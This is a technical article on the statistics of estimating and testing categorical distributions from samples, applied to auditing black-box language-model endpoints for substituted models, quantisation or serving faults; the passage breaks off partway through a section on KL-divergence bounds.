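# Estimating and Testing Categorical Distributions from Samples, and What This Offers for Detecting Changes in Deployed Models

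## What does an auditor who samples a model's answers measure?

A categorical distribution assigns a probability to each of a fixed number of possible outcomes, and these probabilities add up to one. A loaded die, for example, has a categorical distribution over its six faces. Statisticians have drawn conclusions about such distributions from samples since at least 1900, when Karl Pearson introduced the chi-square test. Computer scientists later developed a parallel field, distribution testing, which studies how few samples these conclusions require. In the last few years, researchers have applied the same mathematics to large language models that customers can question over the internet but cannot inspect.

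Such a customer deals with an endpoint, an interface through which a provider serves a model and returns its answers. To audit it, the customer sends one prompt n times, sorts the answers into k categories and counts them. Some time later, the customer repeats this and checks whether the distribution behind the answers has changed. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar procedure to compare relays, companies that resell access to models, with a trusted endpoint. The prompts ask for a choice from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. A rule fixed in advance assigns every reply to exactly one category. Replies that break the format get their own category, because failing to follow instructions is also part of how the endpoint behaves.

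The running example is a prompt that asks for one of four colours. Before a change to the model, it answers blue with probability 0.70, green with 0.15, red with 0.10 and yellow with 0.05. After the change, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. A person reading a handful of replies would not notice the difference.

### Why users ask

The most obvious motive for substituting a model is commercial. Large models are expensive to run, and a provider can save money by quantising the model, which means storing its weights (the numbers learned in training) at lower precision. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists quantisation among the likely substitutions, along with serving a 70-billion-parameter model in place of one with 405 billion. It also notes that a provider might reroute requests to another variant just because the right one is overloaded.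 *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds the pressure to return the first word quickly. There is some evidence that substitution happens. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed a check of model identity, and *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) flagged 7 of 28 endpoints as inconsistent with their references.

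Other changes involve little or no deception. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes how the provider Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. The company had announced the switch, but a customer who missed the announcement would have kept sending requests under the old name.

Faults can also change a model's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that from 5 August of that year, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Users had been complaining since early August, but the company found it hard to distinguish the first complaints from the normal variation in user feedback.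 This is a statistical difficulty that more complaints of the same kind would not necessarily have resolved.

Sampling a model through its API, the programming interface that outside developers call, can miss changes in a product built on the model. In March and April 2026, three changes made the coding tool Claude Code worse: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and an added instruction to be brief. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API was unaffected. An auditor who sampled the API during those weeks would have correctly found no change, even though the tool's users were getting worse results.

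### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary (Llama 3, a model family from Meta, has 128,256 of them) and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

These probabilities form the next-token distribution, from which the serving software draws one token at random. T is the sampling temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose each colour in the example is a single token and the old probabilities hold at T = 1. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Blue then rises from 0.70 to about 0.93 and yellow falls from 0.05 to about 0.005, even though the weights have not changed. An auditor therefore has to hold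 the temperature fixed and assume the provider does too.

When answers are several tokens long, a category's probability is the total probability of all the texts that the sorting rule assigns to it. The auditor therefore measures a distribution over categories for one prompt and one set of sampling settings, as the provider serves the model at that time. Miao and colleagues state that their audit assesses behaviour and does not verify weights. A hidden instruction or an altered temperature can shift the frequencies just as a different model can, so the auditor cannot identify the cause from the counts alone.

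If the n answers are independent draws from the same distribution p, the counts x₁, …, xₖ follow a multinomial distribution:

P(x₁, …, xₖ) = n! / (x₁! ⋯ xₖ!) · p₁^x₁ ⋯ pₖ^xₖ

The product at the end is the probability of one particular sequence of answers, and the factor in front is the number of sequences with the same totals. Ten answers that split into 7 blue, 2 green, 1 red and no yellow have probability 0.067 under the old distribution and 0.048 under the new one, so either could easily have produced them. This calculation assumes that the answers are independent. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) explicitly makes the same assumption to keep the analysis tractable.

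### How far apart are two distributions?

Write p for the old distribution and q for the new. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two give to any event, an event being any set of answers. In the example that event is "anything but blue", whose probability goes from 0.30 to 0.40, so the distance is 0.10. Half the sum of the absolute differences gives the same number:

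TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03) = 0.10

Canonne (2023), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, gives several reasons for preferring this distance. One that matters a good deal to an auditor is that processing the data cannot increase it. Sorting texts into categories is a form of processing, so the distance between two category distributions is at most the distance between the full distributions over texts. A poor choice of categories can shrink it further. If an auditor combined blue and green into one category, 0.85 would become 0.80, and the total variation distance would drop to 0.05.

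The distance is also smaller when a change affects only some requests. If 16% of requests followed the new distribution and the rest followed the old, as might happen with a routing fault, the probability of blue would be 0.684 and the distance would be 0.016.

The chi-square divergence squares each difference and divides by the reference probability, which makes changes in rare answers count for more:

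χ²(q, p) = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ ≈ 0.053

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is an average log-likelihood ratio. With natural logarithms,

KL(q, p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≈ 0.0245

Each answer adds ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) to the evidence for the new distribution over the old. A blue answer adds −0.154, which favours the old distribution, and a yellow one adds +0.470, which favours the new. If the new distribution is the true one, each answer adds 0.0245 on average.

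| Answer | Before (p) | After (q) | Change | Chi-square term | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.0143 | −0.0925 |
| Green | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.05 | 0.0167 | +0.0575 |
| Red | 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.02 | 0.0040 | +0.0219 |
| Yellow | 0.05 | 0.08 | +0.03 | 0.0180 | +0.0376 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0530 | 0.0245 |

Yellow's probability changed by less than a third as much as blue's, yet it adds more to the chi-square divergence. This becomes a problem when an answer had probability zero before. If the new endpoint gives such an answer once in a thousand replies, both the chi-square and the KL divergence of new from old are infinite, but total variation barely increases.

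The Hellinger distance avoids that by comparing square roots. Its square is

H²(p, q) = ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ≈ 0.0059

so H itself is about 0.077. *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* (2020) derives the inequalities ½ TV² ≤ H² ≤ TV, which here read 0.005 ≤ 0.0059 ≤ 0.10. The example lies near the bottom of the permitted range.

Total variation is the easiest of the four measures to interpret, but it has no convenient formula for n answers taken together. When answers are independent, KL divergence adds across them and the quantity 1 − H² multiplies, so n answers give (1 − H²)ⁿ. Gibbs and Su (2002) warn in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* that conventions differ between authors. Some leave out the ½ in the Hellinger formula, which would double the 0.0059, and some reverse the arguments of the chi-square divergence. Reversing the arguments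 changes the values of both the chi-square and KL divergences. In the example, the chi-square divergence measured relative to the new distribution is 0.044, and the KL divergence of old from new is 0.0230.

### Errors, and what counts as a guarantee

A test is a rule that turns the counts into a verdict of "changed" or "not changed". Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports a change when there is none, and its power is the probability that it reports a real change. A crude test for the colour example uses a single answer and reports a change unless that answer is blue. It has a false-alarm rate of 0.30 and a power of 0.40, so it misses the change with probability 0.60. The two error probabilities sum to 0.90. Canonne shows that the lowest sum any one-answer test can achieve is exactly 1 − TV, which is 0.90 here.

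More answers allow better tests. The sample complexity of a task is the smallest number of samples that some procedure needs to reach a stated accuracy or error probability. It depends on k and on ε, the size of the difference (here in total variation) that the auditor wants to measure or detect.

It also depends on which change occurs, which the auditor does not know beforehand. If every red answer turned yellow and nothing else changed, the total variation distance would again be 0.10, but the chi-square divergence would be 0.30, nearly six times its value in the running example. The disappearance of red would be much easier to detect. Theorists usually deal with this uncertainty by taking the minimax view. They judge each procedure by its worst performance over all the distributions it might face (for a test, all those at distance ε or more from the reference) and look for the procedure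 whose worst performance is best. The minimax rate describes how that best guarantee depends on n and k. Canonne fairly calls people in the field "quite pessimistic and paranoid in nature", but that attitude is reasonable for an auditor whose provider may be hiding something. The running example is close to the worst case, because no distribution at distance 0.10 from the old one has a chi-square divergence below about 0.048.

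### Estimating, testing and comparing

People who say that they want to "check the distribution" may mean any of three things, and the sample complexities differ.

In estimation, the auditor wants four probabilities that are, with high confidence, within total variation distance ε of the true ones. The natural estimate is the empirical frequencies, which are the counts divided by n.

An identity test, also known as a one-sample or goodness-of-fit test, decides whether samples came from a known reference distribution or from one at least ε away. Here the auditor knows the reference (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) exactly and draws samples only from the current endpoint. An auditor who can estimate the endpoint's distribution to within ε/2 can decide by comparing the estimate with the reference, so testing never needs more samples than estimating to that accuracy. It often needs far fewer, according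 to *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials* (Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2017). However, a test that detects a change may not reliably show which answers moved or by how much.

In a two-sample test, the auditor knows neither distribution and has only two sets of answers, one earlier and one current. Most endpoint audits are two-sample tests. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses this setup and notes that the first sample can come from the same API at an earlier date. An exactly known reference distribution is less common, but an auditor could get a nearly exact one by running an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on trusted hardware and reading the next-token probabilities for a one-token answer.

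The usual mistake is to measure the old distribution once and then treat the stored frequencies as the true probabilities. Suppose the first hundred answers split into 72 blue, 13 green, 11 red and 4 yellow. Those frequencies are already at total variation distance 0.03 from the true probabilities, nearly a third of the change the auditor hopes to detect. In an identity test, that error would count as evidence that the endpoint has changed. Miao and colleagues also reuse stored answers in every audit, 1,000 per prompt, but they avoid this mistake by keeping the raw counts and running a two-sample test, which allows for the noise in both sets.

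## Why are the counts enough, and when are they not?

An auditor who keeps only the counts loses the order and exact wording of the answers. If the auditor also pools answers from several prompts, the counts no longer show which prompt produced which answer. Losing the order does no harm if the answers are independent draws from one distribution, but losing the wording or the prompt behind each answer can hide a change completely.

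### Fisher's idea of sufficiency

In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Ronald Fisher (1922) described the purpose of statistics as reducing data to a few quantities that ideally keep all the relevant information. He called a statistic (any quantity computed from the sample) sufficient when it keeps all the relevant information. Once we have a sufficient statistic, any other quantity computed from the same sample "throws no further light" on the unknown parameter.

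Estimating from an insufficient statistic takes more observations. For example, one can estimate the spread of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution by averaging either the absolute deviations from the mean or their squares. Fisher calculated that using the absolute deviations takes about 14% more observations to reach the same accuracy.

The modern definition uses conditional probability. A statistic T is sufficient if, given the value of T, the distribution of the full data y no longer depends on the unknown parameter θ. Checking this directly can be awkward, so statisticians usually rely on the factorisation theorem. It states that T is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

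P(y; θ) = g(T(y), θ) · h(y)

where h does not involve θ. Richard Dudley's MIT lecture notes *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003) trace the first version to Jerzy Neyman in 1935 and a much more general one to Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage in 1949.

*Sufficiency*, a teaching note from the University of Ljubljana, gives a short proof for discrete data. If the factorisation holds, the conditional probability of y given T = t is g(t, θ)h(y) divided by the sum of g(t, θ)h(y′) over all data sets y′ with the same t. The factor g is the same in every term, so it cancels and leaves h(y)/Σh(y′), which does not involve θ, so T is sufficient. Conversely, the probability of y is always the probability of its T value times the conditional probability of y given that value. If T is sufficient, this conditional probability does not involve θ and can serve as h.

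### The multinomial case

Let y₁, …, yₙ be the answers in the order they arrived. For independent draws from p, the probability of this one sequence is the product at the end of the multinomial formula:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = p₁^x₁ · p₂^x₂ ⋯ pₖ^xₖ

The sequence enters only through the counts, so the factorisation holds with h = 1 and the counts are sufficient. Dividing by the multinomial probability of the counts shows the same thing directly:

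P(y₁, …, yₙ given the counts) = x₁! ⋯ xₖ! / n!

All the p's have cancelled. Once the totals are fixed, every ordering is equally likely, whatever the distribution.

Suppose the colour prompt returns blue, green, blue, red. Twelve orderings have these totals, since 4!/(2!·1!·1!·0!) = 12.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this exact sequence | 0.00735 | 0.00864 |
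| Probability of the counts (2, 1, 1, 0) | 0.0882 | 0.1037 |
| Probability of the sequence, given the counts | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The sequence and its counts are both 1.18 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old. An auditor can also get this figure by adding up the weight ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) for each answer and exponentiating the sum. Two blues at −0.154 each, a green at +0.288 and a red at +0.182 add up to 0.162, and e^0.162 is 1.18.

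Whether a summary is sufficient depends on which distributions are possible. If only the old and new distributions could occur, the likelihood ratio, a single number, would be sufficient by itself. An auditor who cannot narrow the possibilities needs all the counts. In the terms of Dudley (2013), in *Sufficiency*, they are then minimal sufficient, meaning that they can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. (The last count is redundant if n is known.)

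### Matching any test, error for error

Suppose one auditor has the full sequence and a test that uses the order, while a second auditor has only the counts. The second auditor can write the answers on cards (two blue, one green and one red in the example), shuffle them and apply the first auditor's test to the shuffled sequence. Every ordering is equally likely given the counts, so the shuffled sequence has the same distribution as the original, whatever p is. The two auditors therefore have the same false-alarm rate and the same power against every possible change. In a two-sample test, the second auditor shuffles the earlier and later answers separately.

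*Sufficiency and Estimation* proves the general result that for any decision rule based on the raw data, some rule based on a sufficient statistic has the same expected loss under every distribution. The matching rule may need to be randomised, as the shuffle is.

With four answers, the crude test still reports a change unless the first answer is blue. A test that uses only the counts can match its false-alarm rate of 0.30 and its power of 0.40 by reporting a change with probability equal to the share of answers that are not blue. Working with the counts also makes a better test easy to see. This test always reports a change if three or four answers are not blue, reports one 82% of the time if exactly two are not, and otherwise never does. Its false-alarm rate is also 0.30, but its power is 0.46.

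Conversely, *A Characterization of Sufficiency* (Bahadur, 1955) shows that, in many estimation problems, rules based on a statistic can match all other rules only if the statistic is sufficient. *On a Theorem of Morimoto Concerning Sufficiency for Discrete Distributions* (1975) proves a related result for tests on discrete data. An auditor who reduces the data to a statistic that isn't sufficient should therefore expect to do worse on some task, though perhaps not the one at hand. Bahadur's earlier *Sufficiency and Statistical Decision Functions* (1954) extends the case for sufficient statistics to sequential experiments, in which the results so far determine whether to continue sampling.

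### The frequencies as estimates

Shuffling also improves estimates. Suppose an auditor estimates the probability of blue from the first answer alone, recording 1 if it is blue and 0 if it is not. This estimate is unbiased (right on average), but its variance under the old distribution is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Averaging it over all orderings with the observed counts gives the empirical frequency of blue, which is still unbiased and has variance 0.21/n, or 0.0021 for a hundred answers. This is an example of the Rao–Blackwell theorem, by which replacing an estimate with its average given a sufficient statistic doesn't change its expected value and never increases its variance.

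A different starting estimate might conceivably lead to a better result. For unbiased estimates it cannot, because the counts are complete: the only function of the counts whose expected value is zero for every p is the function that is always zero. With two categories, the expected value of a function g of the count x is

Σ g(x) · n!/(x!(n−x)!) · pˣ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Dividing by (1−p)ⁿ turns this into a polynomial in p/(1−p). A polynomial that is zero over an interval has only zero coefficients, so every g(x) must be zero. If two estimates based on the counts are both unbiased, their difference has expected value zero for every p, so they are the same estimate. The empirical frequency is therefore the unbiased estimate with the smallest variance. The argument needs p to range over an interval, so it fails if only the old and new distributions are possible. It also doesn't rule out a biased estimate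 with a smaller overall error.

The errors in the k frequencies are linked, because a surplus of blue answers has to come at the expense of other colours. Record a single answer as a list of k numbers, with a 1 for the colour that occurred and 0 for the rest. The entry for colour i has variance pᵢ(1−pᵢ). The entries for two different colours are never both 1, so their product is always zero and their covariance is 0 − pᵢpⱼ. Averaging n independent answers divides everything by n. In matrix form, the covariance of the frequencies is

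(diag(p) − ppᵀ)/n

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a hundred answers from the old distribution, the standard errors are 0.046 for blue, 0.036 for green, 0.030 for red and 0.022 for yellow. The correlation between the errors for blue and green is −0.64.

Fisher derived the two-category formula differently, from the curvature of the log-likelihood x ln p + (n−x) ln(1−p). Its second derivative is −x/p² − (n−x)/(1−p)², which averages −n/(p(1−p)). The absolute value of this average is now called the Fisher information. According to the later Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate can have a variance below the reciprocal of the Fisher information, p(1−p)/n. The empirical frequency has exactly that variance at every sample size.

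The same holds for k categories after dropping one redundant frequency. The Fisher information per answer is then a matrix with 1/pᵢ + 1/pₖ on the diagonal and 1/pₖ everywhere else, and its inverse is diag(p) − ppᵀ for the remaining k−1 categories. Chauvin and colleagues start their analysis of first-token audits by treating the frequencies as a sufficient statistic with this covariance. They build their optimal test on the log-likelihood ratio, the weighted sum of counts used above.

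The information matrix also shows that the chi-square divergence measures a change in the probabilities against the sampling noise of one answer. If d is the list of changes in probability, the divergence is dᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)⁻¹d, again with one category dropped, which equals Σ dᵢ²/pᵢ over all categories. In the colour example it is 0.053. With a hundred answers, the best weighted combination of frequencies shifts by √(100 × 0.053) ≈ 2.3 standard errors. Blue's frequency alone shifts by 2.2, so the other three colours add little.

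### When the order carries information

Fisher defined the probability of throwing a five for a die "in its original condition" to exclude the effects of wear. A deployed model may well change while the auditor is sampling, and then the shuffling argument fails.

Suppose a yes/no prompt returns ten yeses followed by ten noes. The chance of yes may have been 50% throughout, or it may have fallen from 90% to 10% halfway through. The sequence is about 127,000 times as likely under the second explanation as under the first, but the counts alone, ten of each, are only 1.8 times as likely, so almost all the evidence is in the order. If the auditor knows when the change would have happened, separate counts from before and after that moment are enough. If not, the auditor should keep the time of every answer. In the routing fault at Anthropic, a single total for the month would have averaged the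 bad hours with the good ones.

Searching through the order for a suspicious stretch can produce false alarms, as the Ljubljana note shows with a roulette wheel. It describes 200,000 simulated runs, each with 370,000 spins of a fair wheel. A chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts are from their expected values, crossed its 1% threshold in 1.03% of runs when it was computed from all the spins. When it was computed from only the worst-looking stretch of 37,000 spins in each run, it crossed the same threshold in 99.57% of runs.

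According to the note, the counts already contain all the information, so one should not examine selected stretches of the series. This is right if the wheel cannot have changed during the series, as the note assumes. An auditor who suspects a change partway through has good reason to examine stretches, but the threshold must then account for the search, for example by being set from a simulation of the worst stretch.

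Dependence between answers also breaks the argument, for instance when a cache returns a stored reply to a repeated question.

### Several prompts

With several prompts there is a separate distribution for each, and the likelihood is a product over prompts as well as answers. The sufficient statistic is the table of counts per prompt. Adding up the rows of that table can destroy the evidence. Suppose an auditor asks two yes/no questions a hundred times each, and the model's tendencies swap:

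| | Expected yeses before | Expected yeses after |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Prompt B | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

Each prompt's distribution has moved by a total variation distance of 0.8, which a handful of each prompt's answers would reveal. But the two prompts have swapped distributions, so the pooled number of yeses has the same distribution as before. No test on the pooled counts can therefore have power above its false-alarm rate, however many answers the auditor collects.

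Pooling can also create a false alarm. If the model stays the same but the second round uses prompt A 150 times and prompt B 50 times, the expected share of yes answers rises from 50% to 70%.

Chauvin and colleagues compute the total variation distance for each prompt and average the results. In the swap, the average is about 0.8, because distances are never negative and so cannot cancel. Averaging avoids the worst effect of pooling, but the average is not a sufficient statistic because it reduces the whole table to one number.

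### Merging answers

Pooling is a form of coarsening, which means treating different outcomes as the same. By the data-processing inequality, processing cannot increase the total variation distance, chi-square divergence, KL divergence or Hellinger distance between two distributions.

For total variation, the reason is that changes in opposite directions partly cancel when two answers merge. For the chi-square divergence, suppose two answers have old probabilities r and s, and these change by a and b. Merging them loses

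a²/r + b²/s − (a+b)²/(r+s) = (as − br)² / (rs(r+s))

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only when a/r = b/s, meaning that both probabilities changed by the same factor. An auditor therefore loses little by merging answers whose probabilities rise or fall in proportion, but loses a lot by merging answers whose probabilities move in opposite directions.

| Categories | Total variation | Chi-square | KL |
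|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, green, red, yellow | 0.10 | 0.0530 | 0.0245 |
| Blue, anything else | 0.10 | 0.0476 | 0.0226 |
| Blue or green, red, yellow | 0.05 | 0.0249 | 0.0110 |

Reducing four colours to "blue or not" removes about a tenth of the chi-square divergence, while merging blue with green removes more than half. But the auditor has to choose the categories before knowing which change will occur.

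Sorting texts into colours is coarsening too, so the counts are sufficient for the distribution over colours but not for the distribution over texts. Suppose the colour probabilities stay the same, with blue at 0.70, but 10% of the old model's blue replies end with a full stop and 90% of the new model's do. The distributions over texts then differ by at least 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 in total variation, but the distributions over colours are identical, so no number of samples will separate the models by colour alone. The order of the sample is unnecessary even for whole texts. Dudley proves that for independent draws from any single distribution of numbers, all orderings of the sample are equally likely given the sorted values, and the same holds for texts. An auditor can therefore safely discard the order of the replies but should keep their text.

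When searching for suitable prompts on commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues keep only the first word of each response. For some models that reason before answering, this is the first word of the reasoning. They point out that the endpoint has already returned the rest of the reasoning, so an auditor could look for differences at later positions without sending more queries. But using the extra text requires more categories or a more complicated model of the data. The number of samples needed to learn a distribution grows with the number of categories, k, which is a good reason not to make the categories as fine as possible.

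### Sufficiency and the choice of prompt

Chauvin and colleagues accept that comparing first tokens is formally a multinomial testing problem with a large literature, but they object that the generic results "do not account for the structure of LLMs" or for the auditor's freedom to design prompts. This is a fair criticism of the theory's usefulness, but the counts remain sufficient even if only some changes to p are possible, because an argument that holds for every distribution also holds for a smaller set of them. Knowing how models change could still help an auditor choose a test on those counts that concentrates its power on likely changes.

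How useful the counts are depends on the prompt. If a model answers "Paris" a hundred times out of a hundred both before and after an update, the counts are sufficient but nearly useless for detecting the change. Chauvin and colleagues therefore express p as a function of the model's weights, the prompt and the temperature, and look for the prompts that make p most sensitive to a small change in the weights, relative to the sampling noise. This leads them to prompts where the model's top two tokens are almost tied.

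## How many samples does it take to learn the distribution?

An auditor who wants to know the four colour probabilities will normally estimate them by the empirical frequencies. Their accuracy depends on the number of answers, the number of categories k, and the measure of error. When error is measured in total variation, the number of answers needed for a given error grows in proportion to k. For an average error of 0.1, about 75 answers are enough for four colours, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can require 2.5 million.

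### The bound for total variation

Write p̂ᵢ for the frequency of category i. Its variance is pᵢ(1−pᵢ)/n. The average size of an error is never more than the square root of the average squared error, so

E|p̂ᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ √(pᵢ(1−pᵢ)/n)

Total variation is half the sum of these errors over the categories:

E[TV(p, p̂)] ≤ (1/(2√n)) Σ √(pᵢ(1−pᵢ))

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of k numbers is at most the square root of k times the sum of their squares. Here the squares add up to 1 − Σpᵢ². This is largest when all the probabilities are equal, and it is then 1 − 1/k. Since k(1 − 1/k) = k − 1,

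E[TV(p, p̂)] ≤ ½ √((k−1)/n)

*Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2014) gives the same bound for the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. To keep the average total variation distance below ε, n = (k−1)/(4ε²) answers are enough. For ε = 0.1, this gives 75 answers at k = 4 and 2.5 million at k = 100,000. Halving the error takes four times as many answers.

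The bound slightly overstates the error. According to Han and colleagues, the worst-case average error in large samples is √((k−1)/(2πn)), about 80% of the bound, and no other estimate has a better worst case in the limit. By that formula, four colours need about 48 answers for an average error of 0.1. The error is smaller still for uneven distributions. With a hundred answers from the old colour distribution, it averages about 0.053, while the bound is 0.087.

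Only categories with positive probability count towards k. If a prompt has 20 possible next tokens, 475 answers bring the average error below 0.1, however large the vocabulary is. The auditor does not need to know which 20 tokens these are, because tokens that never occur have an empirical frequency of zero.

### From an average to a guarantee

An average error of 0.1 still allows larger errors in many samples. An auditor who wants the error to be at most ε with probability 1 − δ needs more answers. Changing one answer moves 1/n from one frequency to another, so it changes the total variation error by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity can stray from its average, then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ

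TV(p, p̂) ≤ ½ √((k−1)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The number of answers needed is therefore of order (k + log(1/δ))/ε². *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) gives this argument and a second one that doesn't use an average. In the second, if the error exceeds ε, some set of categories has a frequency more than ε above its probability. For any one set, the chance of this is at most e^(−2nε²). There are 2ᵏ sets, so the chance that it happens for at least one is at most 2ᵏe^(−2nε²), which is at most δ once n reaches (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²).

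| Answers needed for an error of 0.1 | 4 categories | 100,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| On average | 75 | 2.50 million |
| With 95% probability, first argument | 437 | 2.54 million |
| With 95% probability, second argument | 289 | 3.47 million |

The second argument works better when there are few categories, and the first when there are many. With 100,000 categories, bounding the error with 95% probability instead of on average takes less than 2% more samples, because the error hardly varies from one set of samples to the next.

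### Why no estimate can do much better

Suppose 100,000 almost equally likely tokens form 50,000 pairs. Within each pair, the probability is split 60–40, and a coin toss decides which token gets the larger share. The auditor knows all of this except the results of the tosses. A sample of 100,000 answers contains two per pair on average. The best guess for each pair is that the token that appears more often has the larger share, and this guess is wrong about 40% of the time. A wrong guess misplaces a fifth of the pair's probability, so the total variation error is about 0.08 even with this much prior knowledge.

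Learning which way a pair leans takes about 1/γ² answers from that pair, where γ is the size of the tilt (0.2 in the example). There are k/2 pairs, so the whole task needs on the order of k/γ² answers, and with far fewer the error stays of order γ. Assouad's lemma turns this reasoning into a proof. The log(1/δ) part of the rate comes from the simpler problem of estimating a single coin's bias with high confidence. The empirical frequencies are therefore the best possible estimate in total variation, up to constant factors.

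### Squared error

The number of answers the auditor needs depends heavily on the loss, the measure of error. Under squared error, Σ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)², the empirical frequencies have an average loss of (1 − Σpᵢ²)/n. This is at most (1 − 1/k)/n, a bound that barely depends on k.

Here the frequencies are not quite minimax. In the 1950s Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła found the estimate with the smallest worst-case loss:

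p̂ᵢ = (xᵢ + √n/k) / (n + √n)

It amounts to adding √n imaginary answers, spread equally over the categories. With a hundred real answers and four colours, each colour gets 2.5 extra. The addition pulls every frequency towards 1/k, which reduces the variance and introduces a bias. In the sum of the two, the terms that involve p cancel, and the average loss is

(1 − 1/k) / (√n + 1)²

for every p. This estimate also has the lowest possible loss on average when p itself is drawn from a certain distribution (a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to √n/k). If another estimate had a smaller worst-case loss, its loss would be smaller for every p, and so also on that average, which is impossible.

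The improvement is small and does not hold for every distribution. At n = 100 and k = 4, the minimax estimate has a loss of 0.0062 and the frequencies have a worst-case loss of 0.0075. On the old colour distribution, however, the frequencies have a loss of only 0.0048. An auditor who expects lopsided answers is better off with the frequencies.

Squared error can also be small when the estimate is nearly useless. Suppose we draw 10,000 samples from a uniform distribution on 100,000 tokens. The square root of the average squared error is 0.01. But the sample contains at most 10,000 different tokens, so the estimate assigns zero probability to tokens that together hold at least 90% of the true probability, and the total variation error is at least 0.9.

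### KL and chi-square loss

KL(p, p̂), with the true distribution first, penalises underestimated probabilities. This matters to an auditor who plans to use the estimates in a log-likelihood ratio, because a possible answer with an estimated probability of zero would count as infinitely strong evidence. Fifty answers from the old colour distribution contain no yellow 7.7% of the time, in which case the raw frequency of yellow is zero and the KL loss is infinite. More answers make this less likely but never impossible, so the expected KL loss of the raw frequencies is infinite at every sample size. The same is true of the chi-square loss χ²(p, p̂).

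Smoothing solves the problem. The oldest version, which goes back to Laplace, adds one to every count:

p̂ᵢ = (xᵢ + 1) / (n + k)

Its chi-square loss is (n+k) Σ pᵢ²/(xᵢ+1) − 1. The count xᵢ has a binomial distribution, for which

E[1/(xᵢ+1)] = (1 − (1−pᵢ)ⁿ⁺¹) / ((n+1)pᵢ) ≤ 1/((n+1)pᵢ)

Substituting this leaves Σpᵢ = 1, and therefore

E[χ²(p, p̂)] ≤ (n+k)/(n+1) − 1 = (k−1)/(n+1)

*On Learning Distributions from their Samples* (Kamath, Orlitsky and colleagues, 2015) gives tight bounds on the lowest possible loss for both chi-square and total variation.

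Because the logarithm is concave, KL is at most ln(1 + χ²), and the expected KL loss is at most ln((n+k)/(n+1)), which is below (k−1)/n. Canonne, Sun and Suresh (2023), in *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence*, report the same bound and note that it is tight for large n. The logarithmic bound is exact for a model that always gives the same answer. The loss in that case comes from adding one to each of the other k−1 counts, which takes probability away from that answer.

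The best possible worst-case loss is half as large, (k−1)/(2n) plus a term that shrinks faster than 1/n. The factor of one half arises because KL divergence is about half the chi-square divergence when the two distributions are close. The average chi-square divergence of the observed frequencies from the true distribution is Σ(1−pᵢ)/n = (k−1)/n, whatever the probabilities are. Dietrich Braess and Thomas Sauer showed in 2004 that an estimate whose added constant depends on the counts reaches this limit. For four colours and a hundred answers, the limit is 0.015, and add-one smoothing guarantees 0.029.

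Putting the estimate first, as in KL(p̂, p), keeps the divergence finite for the raw frequencies, because an answer with probability zero never occurs in the sample. Canonne and colleagues describe minimizing this divergence as a much easier goal, for which the raw frequencies achieve the best rate up to a constant.

### Rare failures under KL loss

High-probability guarantees are harder to obtain for KL. The square of the total variation error is of order (k + ln(1/δ))/n with probability 1 − δ, and it would be natural to expect the same for KL. van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, proved that the true rate is worse. It lies between

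(k + ln k · ln(1/δ))/n and (k ln ln k + ln k · ln(1/δ))/n

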